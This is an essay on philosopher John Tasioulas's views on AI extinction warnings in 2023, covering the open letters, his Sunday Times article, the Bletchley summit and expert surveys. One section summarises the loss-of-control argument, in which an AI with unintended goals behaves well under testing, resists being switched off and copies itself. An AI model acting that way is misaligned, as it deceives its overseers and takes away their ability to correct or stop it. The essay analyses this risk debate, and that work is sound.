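# John Tasioulas on AI extinction warnings and the 2023 debate

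## The extinction warnings of 2023 and Tasioulas's place in the debate

John Tasioulas is a moral and legal philosopher who directed the Institute for Ethics in AI at the University of Oxford from 2020 to 2025. In 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and company heads warned that AI could cause human extinction, and governments began to treat that possibility as a policy matter. Tasioulas agreed that AI was dangerous but disliked this way of describing the danger. In May 2023 he and a co-author told newspaper readers not to "fall prey to the doom-mongers". In November, after an international summit on AI safety, he called the emphasis on existential risk too narrow and perhaps "deeply misleading". Few of his other public remarks directly address the question, so an account of his position has to rely mainly on those two texts and consider each in light of what had happened by the time he wrote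 it.

### A human rights theorist turns to AI

Tasioulas spent most of his career on law and rights. He studied philosophy and law at Melbourne, then wrote an Oxford doctorate on moral relativism under the influential legal philosopher Joseph Raz. He taught at Oxford, held chairs at University College London and King's College London, and returned to Oxford in 2020 as the new institute's first director. Schmidt Sciences' profile *John Tasioulas* lists punishment, human rights and international law as the subjects of his recent writing.

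Tasioulas defends the orthodox view of human rights, which holds that people have these rights simply because they are human. A rival school defines human rights by their political role, for instance as grounds on which other states may intervene. He also thinks that human rights rest on several different human interests, together with the equal dignity of persons, and he was similarly wary of relying on a single measure in AI. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, Tasioulas (2022) objected to the "optimizing mindset" he found among computer scientists and economists, and sketched a "humanistic" ethics to replace it.

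In February 2023, a month before the first of that year's open letters, Oxford announced that Tasioulas had won an AI2050 Senior Fellowship from Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. (The funder's website lists him with the 2022 fellows.) The grant supported a three-year project with Hélène Landemore, a Yale political scientist who studies participatory democracy. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford philosopher launches project to explore the ethics of AI*, they planned to ask whether the age of AI calls for new human rights, whether people should have a right to a human decision in some domains, and whether AI tools could make democracy more participatory. These questions did not include extinction, so Tasioulas had settled on other priorities before the warnings began. He was still worried about AI. An undated University of Oxford profile describes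 his "real fears" about its use in weapons and warfare, and more immediate fears about individual dignity and democratic society.

### What the warnings were about

An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of otherwise permanently destroying humanity's prospects. A permanent worldwide tyranny would qualify even if everyone lived through it, but a war that killed a billion people would not if the survivors could rebuild. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher most closely associated with the idea, also worked at Oxford, where UnHerd interviewed him as director of the Future of Humanity Institute. The university therefore housed a centre of research on existential risk as well as one of that field's better-known critics.

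Most of the worry concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses humans across most intellectual tasks. In The Sunday Times' *Time is running out* (2023), Tasioulas and Nigel Shadbolt, the Oxford computer scientist who was his co-author in May, described AGI as systems that "equal or surpass humans and could do away with us". This definition includes the danger, which is better kept separate because people who agree that AGI is coming still disagree about whether it would threaten anyone's survival.

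The argument that AI would cause human extinction depends on people losing control of it. A group of leading AI scientists published a version of this argument in *Science* in May 2024, and the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024) summarised it for the public. In outline, the argument is that companies are competing to build systems that act on their own and outperform people at most cognitive work. Nobody knows how to guarantee that such a system will pursue the goals its makers intended, so training may leave it with somewhat different ones. Money, computing power and freedom from interruption help with almost any goal, so a capable system has a reason to acquire them and to stop people from switching it off. It might behave well under testing, win the trust of the people around it and copy itself onto other machines. If much of the economy and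 the armed forces came to depend on such systems, people might be unable to regain control. Humanity could then die out because the systems turned weapons on people or used up what they need to live.

The conclusion depends on all of these steps, and critics have contested each one. Developers might learn to instil the right goals, or notice the wrong ones in time to correct them. A system might escape control and do great damage without killing everyone. Brookings quotes a formula that the impact of AI depends in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on whether anyone can control it. Tasioulas's project with Landemore is almost wholly about the short-term question of who controls AI.

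### From the pause letter to the extinction statement

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, issued the first big warning of the year, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and imposed by governments if the companies could not arrange it quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared, externally audited safety protocols strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories' requests to policymakers included new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

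Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May there were 27,565. The Future of Life Institute (2023) admitted that some early names were false and had been added maliciously after the letter leaked. The genuine signatories held a broad range of opinions. They included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who are two of the most prominent scientists in the field, as well as the economist Daron Acemoglu and the AI researcher Gary Marcus. Vincent Conitzer, who was head of technical AI engagement at Tasioulas's institute, also signed. The organisers printed the names of prominent signatories under the letter, a tiny fraction of the total, and Tasioulas's is not among them.

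The pause letter warned about more than extinction, a word that does not occur in its text. The signatories asked about propaganda and the automation of fulfilling jobs, as well as nonhuman minds that might "replace us" and the loss of control over civilisation. They added that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", a view very close to one Tasioulas published about six weeks later.

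On 1 May, news broke that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. Hinton was 75 and had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the methods behind modern AI. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported his view that scientists should make sure they can control AI before they expand it further. He wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could discuss the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", and added that the company had acted very responsibly. Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023) reported that he feared convincing fake images in the near future, and later the loss of jobs and possibly of humanity.

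Tasioulas and Shadbolt published their article six days later, on 7 May. They opened it with a survey of AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk and with Hinton's resignation, and these are the warnings they had in mind. The best-known warning of the year, the extinction statement signed by hundreds of experts, appeared on 30 May, more than three weeks after the article. The line about doom-mongers was therefore not a retort to that statement, though later readers may easily take it for one.

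The statement came from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, and consists of one sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories asked for no pause, law or new institution. The organisers wanted to make severe risks easier to talk about and to show worried experts how many others shared their concern. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, went further in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) by calling for the kind of international cooperation that had reduced the risk of nuclear war. He also mentioned misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks. The statement leaves out these immediate risks, which makes it the clearest example of what critics mean by extinction-risk framing, the practice of presenting the possible end of humanity as the main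 reason to govern AI.

In a report for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on the same day, Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed, which led Goudarzi to ask why people with such grave fears kept building and releasing the technology. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed too. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out that Yann LeCun of Meta, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign.

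Many philosophers signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, including David Chalmers, Daniel Dennett and Peter Singer, and Hilary Greaves, William MacAskill and Toby Ord from Oxford. Conitzer signed again. Another signatory was Audrey Tang, the Taiwanese digital minister whose experiments in citizen participation Tasioulas and Shadbolt had held up as a model three weeks earlier. Tang's signature suggests that a person could want citizens to have more say over AI and also rank the risk of extinction from AI with nuclear war.

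Tasioulas, Shadbolt and Landemore are not on the displayed list of several hundred signatories. The website does not display every signature at once, so Tasioulas probably did not sign, though this is not certain. He has made no known public comment on the statement. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* gathered responses from British academics, including his colleague Carissa Véliz but not him. Véliz, like several others, worried that the emphasis on extinction was a distraction, but her opinion is not evidence of his. On 31 May, the day after the statement appeared, Tasioulas hosted a talk by the computer scientist Emmanuel Maggiori titled "What is more worrying: AI or its hype?", according to OxTalks' *Professor John Tasioulas*. The talk was part of a series of Wednesday lunchtime seminars, so the timing is probably a coincidence, and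 hosting a speaker does not imply agreement.

Two of the academics who did respond disagreed about the burden of proof. Nello Cristianini of the University of Bath complained that the signatories had not described any specific path to the death of eight billion people, and thought it was their job to do so. Martyn Thomas, an emeritus professor at Gresham College, asked readers to imagine a large number of superintelligent aliens with access to the internet, and to consider whether they could find a way to eliminate humanity, perhaps by devising one deadly virus after another. He argued that if nobody can show this is impossible, it is prudent to treat it as a threat. Thomas's standard is very easy to meet, because hardly anything can be shown to be impossible. But Cristianini's demand may be too strict. A beginner can be confident of losing to a chess grandmaster without being able to name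 the moves. That confidence comes from a record of how such games end, though, and in 2023 nobody had a comparable record for AI.

### Bletchley Park

By autumn, heads of government had taken up the subject. The British government held its AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking site. Reuben College (2023), an Oxford college whose president had reviewed the briefing papers, said the summit aimed to consider the risks of AI and how countries could reduce them together. About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society attended. Twenty-eight countries, including China, signed a declaration on the opportunities and risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at the time. Oxford Sparks' *Leading AI nations convene for day one of the UK AI Summit* (2023) reported the agreement on the first afternoon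 and included a caution from Robert Trager, who directs Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, that it gave little detail about how countries would cooperate.

Tasioulas's reaction appeared on 3 November, along with those of more than a dozen colleagues, in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023). It is the closest he is known to have come to answering the extinction statement, which was five months old by then. His complaint about a "doomster" framing may well cover that statement, but the only document he mentions is the summit's declaration.

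On 21 November he joined the University of Oxford panel *Is the existential threat of AI overhyped?* at Jesus College. According to the programme, Shadbolt introduced the discussion, and the other speakers included Jakob Foerster, an Oxford engineer who had signed the May statement. The programme gives only the question and the names, so we can't safely infer Tasioulas's answer from it.

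## The Sunday Times article of May 2023

Tasioulas and Shadbolt, the director and a senior scientist of the Institute for Ethics in AI, published "Time is running out: six ways to contain AI" on 7 May 2023. Despite the headline, their first piece of advice was not to fall prey to doom-mongers. Newspaper editors usually write the headlines, so the urgency may not have been the authors' own, but the text is urgent too. It begins with a survey in which, they said, half of AI researchers saw a 10 per cent risk of human extinction, followed by Hinton's resignation and a White House meeting at which officials threatened AI companies with new regulation. Tasioulas and Shadbolt then gave their own reasons to fear the technology. AI might destroy jobs, autonomous weapons might violate the laws of war, and machines might replace so many everyday interactions that the world became more dehumanised.

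Both men signed the article, and nothing in it shows who wrote which part. Tasioulas himself certainly feared a dehumanised world. In a Sunday Times feature of 29 January 2023, which survives in extract as the Schwarzman Centre's *How do we stop the robot takeover?*, he described a society in which automated systems make the decisions that affect people. People accept this as a way of having their preferences fulfilled, but they become passive and come to think that human action is futile. Tasioulas did not present such a society as an existential risk, though it could arguably count as one if it were worldwide and permanent.

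### The six proposals

The first proposal opens with the advice about doom-mongers. The second is that people should not build or use something merely because they can. Tasioulas and Shadbolt rejected the idea that AI is unstoppable, because people make choices about it at every level, from a family deciding whether to buy a social robot as company for an ageing parent to governments negotiating a treaty. Technology companies like to blame market forces, but Tasioulas and Shadbolt thought that wanting to dominate a market did not justify using the public as guinea pigs by releasing AI without proper safety tests. Many signatories of the pause letter would have agreed.

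The third proposal is a warning against over-regulation. A dean of Chicago's law school once joked that there is no "law of the horse", despite the animal's importance in history. Contract law governs the sale of a horse and negligence law covers its kicks, so lawyers have never needed separate rules for horses. Tasioulas and Shadbolt thought the same might be true of AI. They cited Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore, who had shown that general legal principles can deal with many of the problems AI causes. For example, responsibility for an AI system's decision could fall on its user, maker or seller, depending on the situation. They feared that a comprehensive scheme specific to AI would be complicated and unprincipled, and gave the European Union's proposed AI Act, with its advance list of "high risk" domains, as a possible example.

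This approach suits harms that leave a victim who can sue and a defendant who can pay. Someone unfairly refused a loan by an automated system can go to court. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and no company could compensate for a disaster that killed millions, so the prospect of damages would do little to prevent either. Governments deal with dangers of that size by requiring permission in advance, as they do for nuclear reactors, usually under special rules.

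Tasioulas and Shadbolt seem to have accepted this at the international level, where their fifth proposal was to seek a truce in the AI arms race. (Their fourth, that informed citizens should deliberate about AI instead of leaving ethics to technical specialists such as Stuart Russell, belongs with Tasioulas's wider moral theory.) Any state that slows down for ethical reasons, they wrote, risks handing a devastating advantage to less scrupulous rivals. They therefore wanted a global system of regulation akin to nuclear arms control, with minimal standards that countries of different ideologies could accept. The leading democracies might first agree guidelines among themselves, then see how far they had to dilute them to bring in China. Britain, somewhere between a libertarian United States and a "Napoleonic" EU, might help broker the deal. They described the compromise as "giving up on the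 best to avoid the very worst" and admitted that the prospects looked bleak.

They did not explain what the very worst would be. They may have meant extinction, but they had already listed autonomous weapons among their fears, and an arms race in those would be reason enough for a treaty. Still, they chose nuclear arms control as their model three weeks before the signatories of the extinction statement ranked AI with nuclear war. States built nuclear arms control for one technology, which also makes it about as far from the law of the horse as regulation can get. The two proposals can be reconciled if ordinary law handles most domestic uses of AI and a short list of international rules covers the gravest dangers, but the article does not spell out that division.

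The last proposal is to help AI become a force for good. Tasioulas and Shadbolt expected it to speed up drug discovery and early diagnosis, improve understanding of climate change and work with artists. They did not call for a pause, which would have delayed these benefits.

### Where the 10 per cent came from

The article's opening sentence does not name the survey, but the numbers fit AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, contacted about 4,271 people who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences. It received 738 responses, some of them partial, a response rate of 17 per cent. For the main question, respondents assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divided 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely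 bad (e.g. human extinction)".

On that question, 48 per cent of respondents gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 10 per cent. The newspaper's rounding to half is harmless, but its version differs from the survey in more important ways. An extremely bad outcome need not be extinction, and respondents assumed that the machines would arrive. The "half of researchers" were about 270 of the 559 people who answered the question. The median answer was 5 per cent, and a quarter of respondents gave zero.

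AI Impacts also asked small groups about extinction more directly. Grace, Stewart and colleagues repeated the survey in the autumn of 2023, after the article and both open letters, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They drew on six publication venues instead of two and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15 per cent.

| Outcome | 2022 | 2023 |
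|---|---|---|
| Long-run effect of machine intelligence is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | median 5%, mean 14% (559 people) | median 5%, mean 9% (2,704 people) |
| AI advances cause extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | median 5%, mean 15.7% (149 people) | median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321 people) |
| Human inability to control AI causes the same | median 10%, mean 20.5% (162 people) | median 10%, mean 19.4% (661 people) |
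| AI advances cause the same within 100 years | no such question | median 5%, mean 14.4% (655 people) |

The question about losing control comes closest to supporting the article. Its median answer was 10 per cent, so at least half the group gave 10 per cent or more, but only 162 people were in that group in 2022. On the main question, the share of respondents who gave at least 10 per cent fell from 48 to 38 per cent between the two surveys, while answers to the direct questions barely changed. In both years, worried researchers may have been more likely to reply, though nobody knows by how much. The article's opening figure was therefore a loose summary of a real result, and a figure of 5 per cent, with a note that answers varied widely, would have given readers a better idea of what the typical respondent thought.

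### The case against deferring to the experts

Tasioulas and Shadbolt opened with the experts' fears, then gave reasons not to be carried away by them. Experts are human, so they are prone to doom-mongering and to awe at powerful technology. People also tend to magnify the significance of their own field, "for good or ill". AI scientists disagree about where the threats lie and whether AGI is close.

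The point about human weakness applies to everyone, including epidemiologists who warn of pandemics and people who would rather not think about disasters. It would count against AI researchers in particular only if they were unusually prone to gloom, and the article contains no evidence that they are. Most of them make their living from AI, which gives them a motive to play down its dangers. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, so doom-monger is a poor description of the typical researcher.

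The suspicion that experts overrate the importance of their own field fits the surveys better. In 2022 respondents gave an average probability of 24 per cent to an extremely good future and 14 per cent to an extremely bad one, a high total for extreme outcomes. People who overrated their work would answer this way, but so would people whose work really was that important, and the survey cannot separate the two. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) raises a similar difficulty. It describes a survey in which the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. Perhaps knowing the arguments makes people worry, or perhaps people who are already worried are more likely to read them.

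Disagreement among scientists is a reason to be less certain, but it doesn't make the calmer side more likely to be right. Someone who cannot tell which group is right should give some weight to both. The dispute in the article was also about when AGI would arrive, and a scientist who expects it in forty years may fear it as much as one who expects it in four.

The authors wrote that "of course" people should take the fears of AI experts seriously. They said the scientists' admission that the workings of these systems are often opaque even to them certainly deserved attention. This concession is significant because the argument for extinction risk depends partly on developers being unable to check what goals a system has acquired, and opacity is the main reason they might be unable to do so. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed expected the problem to last. Only 20 per cent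 gave better than even odds that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices.

### How much should bias count?

If AI researchers exaggerate, it is natural to discount their estimates. If they exaggerate tenfold, the article's 10 per cent becomes 1 per cent, which for 8 billion people means 80 million expected deaths. Expected deaths are the probability multiplied by the number who would die, though the actual outcome would be that either nearly everyone dies or nobody does. Policymakers would normally treat a hazard with that expected toll as a very high priority. Even if the median answer of 5 per cent is exaggerated a hundredfold, the expected toll is still 4 million.

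Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, generalises this point. The odds of danger after a warning equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times as likely experts are to issue the warning if the danger is real as they are if it is not. Doom-mongers would warn in either case, so a listener who began at 1 per cent should stay at 1 per cent. If experts are twice as likely to warn of a real danger as of an imaginary one, the listener should move to about 2 per cent. Bias of this sort can make a warning worthless, but it can't make the danger less likely than it seemed before the warning.

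Tasioulas and Shadbolt could reply that these sums begin with a number that has no evidential basis, and that dividing it by ten doesn't make it meaningful. This is their best available answer, though they did not give it in the article. Much of the support for it comes from Grace and colleagues, who cautioned that AI researchers have no known skill at forecasting and that wording strongly affects the answers. They cited research by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the question was put. People who first saw the odds of other unlikely events gave much lower figures. A change of that size would turn 80 million expected deaths into about 80. AI researchers may be steadier than college graduates, but their answers have also been somewhat incoherent. In 2022 their median probability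 of extinction through loss of control was twice their median for extinction from AI by any route, which cannot be right, since the second includes the first. AI Impacts pointed out that different people had answered the two questions and suggested chance as one explanation, along with the tendency to find a more detailed story more believable.

The reply succeeds against anyone who treats 80 million as a measurement. It also makes the point about doom-mongering redundant, because if the estimates are noise, the temperament of the people who made them is irrelevant. But it doesn't show that the risk is small, since someone with no reliable estimate has no more reason to believe one in a million than one in ten. The only way forward is to assess how plausible each step is in the argument that humans could lose control of AI, which a short newspaper article had no room to do.

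### Self-driving cars and the distance to AGI

Tasioulas and Shadbolt reported the dispute over when AGI would arrive without taking a side. The sceptics they described cited failed predictions that self-driving cars would take over the streets, and argued that AGI would need decades of research and perhaps an entirely new approach. Both points were reasonable in May 2023 but are harder to defend at the end of 2026.

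Waymo, a sister company of Google, now sells rides in driverless cars in 14 cities, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, 50 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Driverless cars are still far from taking over the streets. From July to September, remote staff had to help Waymo's cars about four times per hundred rides, and earlier in the year the company kept its cars off freeways for more than two months. Forecasters in the 2010s got the date wrong, but it was also a mistake to conclude from their failure that the technology would not work.

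The best-known measure of general progress is the "time horizon" from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In METR's original chart, the leading models' time horizon doubled every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measure in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update added tasks that take people far longer, and progress on work with checkable answers was still exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI is also speeding up its own development. METR found in another report that month that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating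 Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the speed-up.

Statisticians have criticised the time horizon measure without overturning the trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, showed that equal multiples are not equally hard. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation tried, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

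A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Models also do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America reported that when METR had models design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the results useful. Even on this task, the newest models had improved within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

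None of this fixes a date for AGI, but a sceptic who still expects it to take decades must now assume either that a steep trend will soon flatten or that AI will take far longer to match people's judgement than it took to match their programming. In 2022 the surveyed researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. By the autumn of 2023, months after the article, they had moved that date to 2047.

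## The Bletchley Park comment and the ethics behind it

In a three-paragraph comment on the Bletchley Park summit, Tasioulas said the signatories of the summit's declaration had stretched the word "safety" to cover human rights and the United Nations' development goals as well as threats to life, or "Pretty much all values under the sun". He hoped this was a tacit admission that "the doomster 'existential risk' framing was unduly restrictive if not also deeply misleading". He also gave the University of Oxford two less flattering explanations. The framing might have been a publicity move from the start, or an attempt to find a politically neutral idea that could unite rival factions.

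Tasioulas thought the declaration's value might be largely symbolic, as a signal that political leaders took AI seriously. Somebody still had to turn its values into regulation, and he wanted citizens to take part rather than leave the work to "technocratic elites". He wrote that China's inclusion was perhaps the summit's biggest achievement, because meaningful global regulation was impossible without China.

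### How well the comment fits the declaration

Tasioulas was right that the document is broad. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories hoped that AI would help to realise human rights and the development goals, and they listed ten issues as critically important. But "safety" is only the sixth, alongside fairness, accountability and privacy, so the signatories hardly used the word to cover the others. They used "particular safety risks" much more narrowly, to mean risks from the most capable models, through deliberate misuse or a failure of control. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and their agenda for further work concentrates on frontier AI.

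The declaration does not use the words "extinction" or "existential", which may be why Tasioulas thought its authors had moved on. Yet it includes an important step in the argument for extinction risk, the possibility that a capable system will not do what people intend, and omits only the worst result. It adds other concerns without retracting the fear of catastrophe. Of his three explanations, the search for common ground fits best, since governments as different as those of China, Saudi Arabia and the United States could each find their own priorities in the text.

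British policy later narrowed. The government launched an AI Safety Institute at the summit, and according to eWeek its original aim was to explore all the risks, including social harms. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK Government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, focused the institute on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee's chair that other parts of his department were dealing with bias. He added that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

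This is weak evidence about what governments meant in 2023, because Britain had since changed its government, and the institute's chair maintained that it had focused on security from the start. Still, if Tasioulas hoped that Bletchley had settled the argument in favour of a broad idea of safety, the British government disappointed him within sixteen months.

### Many values, and no single scale

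Tasioulas does not explain in the comment why he considers the existential-risk framing too restrictive. The reasons are in the humanistic ethics he had outlined the year before, whose three main features are a plurality of values, attention to procedures as well as outcomes, and participation.

Tasioulas thinks that human well-being includes achievement, understanding, friendship and play, that morality includes justice, fairness, charity and the common good, and that no single concept covers them all. Even human rights, the subject of much of his career, do not cover AI's wider damage to the environment or values such as mercy, to which nobody has a right. He also thinks that values are often incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can rank every option. For example, teaching may suit someone better than surgery, but several other careers may be no worse for that person than teaching.

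Tasioulas cares about participation because he thinks a good life consists largely of successful activity. A government could make everyone content by putting a happiness drug in the water supply, but the people who drank it would only be passive recipients. For the same reason, he doubts that a universal basic income could make up for mass job losses, unless people found other activities as fulfilling as work.

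A government that judged AI only by whether it might end humanity would miss all of this. But extinction risk could be the main reason to govern AI without being the only one, and a pluralist can rank survival very high, since extinction would end friendship, justice and democracy together. Incommensurability doesn't rule out such a ranking, because Tasioulas accepts that some decisions are better than others even where none is best. Preventing everyone's death at a moderate sacrifice looks like a clear case of a better decision. His pluralism is a stronger objection to a calculation in which any cut in extinction risk, however tiny, automatically outweighs a serious injustice, because that calculation needs the common scale he says is often missing.

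The charge that the framing is "deeply misleading" needs separate support. In the 2022 essay, Tasioulas gave three reasons for concentrating on narrow AI, which performs limited tasks such as recognising faces. One was that he seriously doubted AGI would emerge in the foreseeable future, and this reason has weakened most as AI has advanced. Another was his objection to how discussions of AGI define intelligence. Stuart Russell, for example, treats it as skill in achieving goals, whatever they are, so a machine that wiped out humanity to make more paper clips could count as superintelligent. Tasioulas finds this conception impoverished. He may be right about the word, but such a machine would be just as dangerous whether or not it was called intelligent.

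His remaining reason was that AGI often distracts people from more immediate questions. He made this argument more bluntly in *Greek Australian philosopher John Tasioulas on Artificial Intelligence and ethics*, an undated interview, probably from 2023, with the Greek Herald, a Greek-Australian newspaper. He told Karagiannis that the technology industry often seeks to divert attention to "highly speculative scenarios of existential risk". He also criticised journalists for clickbait about an imminent robot apocalypse. These claims concern motives and public attention, so no theory of value can establish them.

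### The dispute with Russell over preferences

Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) is about how to keep control of machines more capable than people. Tasioulas used it as his main example of preference utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that best fulfils people's preferences overall. In the University of Oxford's *Embedding philosophy in the ethics of AI*, he called the AI field's version of utilitarianism "crude" and suggested that it appeals to engineers because it turns ethics into collecting data on what people want and then optimising.

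His best-known style of objection uses an example from ancient Rome. Suppose that ten Christians face the lions, and that each one's wish to live has a strength of 1,000. If 50,000 spectators each want to watch them die with a strength of 1, the preferences for their deaths total 50,000, against 10,000 for their survival. (The numbers are illustrative, and Tasioulas gave none.) The Christians' rights are supposed to rule out that result, but they have no separate weight in the sum. He added that many preferences rest on racism, sexism or false information, and that oppressed people may adapt theirs to what they can get. He argued that ethics has to ask what people's preferences should be, a question he thought Russell reached only in the last few pages.

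That is a little unfair to Russell, who devoted much of an earlier chapter to the defects of human preferences. He proposed machines whose only aim is to realise human preferences, but which start out uncertain about them and learn them from people's behaviour. By preferences he meant everything a person might care about, including other people's welfare. The machine would also have to allow for mistakes by looking for the aim behind them, since someone who loses a game of Go has played losing moves without wanting to lose. On malice, Russell drew on the economist John Harsanyi, who held that a desire to see others suffer should carry no moral weight. Russell found changes in preferences harder to deal with, because a machine built to satisfy people might do so more easily by altering what they want.

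Harsanyi's rule protects the Christians because it excludes the 50,000 spectators' malicious preferences from the sum, but it does not protect rights in general. If each of the 50,000 merely wanted cheaper bread, and killing ten innocent people would provide it, their preferences would still count, and killing the ten would still produce the higher total. Tasioulas also has the stronger argument about adaptation. People who had grown used to letting machines decide everything might no longer mind, and a system that read their preferences perfectly would detect no problem. Only a standard independent of those preferences could show that they had lost something.

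None of this much weakens the case for worrying about extinction. A believer in absolute rights has as much reason as a utilitarian to object to the death of everyone alive. Russell's technical problem, how to stop a powerful machine from pursuing the wrong goal, would also remain if its makers replaced preferences with human rights or Aristotle's virtues. They would still have to get those values into the machine and check that they had succeeded, which might be harder with a longer list of values.

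### The accurate robot judge

The clearest example of a harm that the extinction framing leaves out is being sentenced by an AI judge, even a good one. If a court used an AI system to sentence burglars, and the system made fewer mistakes than human judges, treated like cases alike and threatened nobody's life, a defendant it sentenced to eighteen months might still have grounds for complaint.

Part of the complaint is about the reasons given for decisions. In *Why AI Is A Threat*, a talk he gave in Athens in 2024, Tasioulas (2025) described Lex Machina, a system that he said could predict the outcome of American patent cases as well as a top attorney. It used facts such as the judge's name, the law firms involved and the money at stake. None of these could justify a ruling, however accurate the prediction, because a defendant is owed reasons that he can understand and that bear on what he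 did.

A human judge can also take responsibility for sending someone to prison. If she shortens a sentence because of the hardship that led to the crime, she can express the thought that she might have done the same in the offender's place. A machine could impose the same sentence, but it has never lived a human life. In the 2022 essay, Tasioulas connected this with an ideal of reciprocity among citizens, which he considers central to the rule of law. He thinks medicine is different because a cancer patient mainly wants the right diagnosis and may not care who or what produces it.

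Engineers could meet some of these objections, perhaps by building a system that considers only legally relevant facts and gives its reasons in plain language. They could not make it a fellow citizen, which is why Tasioulas has explored a right to a human decision in some domains. In the interview with Karagiannis, he said only that "maybe" such a right exists.

The opposing case is also strong. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein have argued for using algorithms to reduce "noise", the unwanted variation between human judges. A defendant facing two years from a harsh judge might gladly accept one year from a machine. Tasioulas replied that some of this variation is legitimate. A bail decision, for instance, involves the chance of reoffending, the gravity of the charge and the effect of detention on the accused's dependents, and reasonable judges can weigh these differently.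 He conceded that consistency also matters and that the two are hard to balance. A court could keep a human judge and give her the machine's advice, but if she approved every recommendation, the defendant would gain little from her involvement.

The example of robot judges shows that AI can wrong people without endangering them. It leaves open how much attention that wrong deserves compared with a small chance of extinction. Someone who signed the May 2023 statement could consistently oppose robot judges too.

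### Democratic control and Taiwan's experiment

When the Greek Herald asked Tasioulas about the greatest dangers of AI, he first named the danger that democratic decisions would not steer its development. He feared that it would instead enrich large companies or strengthen authoritarian governments. Technical experts can explain what a system does, but he does not think their expertise entitles them to decide what risks are worth taking or which jobs people should keep. He expects democratic decisions to be better because they draw on more points of view. He also values them for their own sake, since citizens who deliberate together treat each other as free and equal.

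His favourite model is Taiwan. After students occupied government buildings there in 2014 to stop a trade deal with China, activists built vTaiwan, a platform where citizens, officials and experts discuss proposed laws online and in person. MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) reports that online users post comments and vote other people's comments up or down, but cannot reply, which discourages trolls. Software groups people who vote alike and displays the groups on a map, so users can see which comments win support on both sides.

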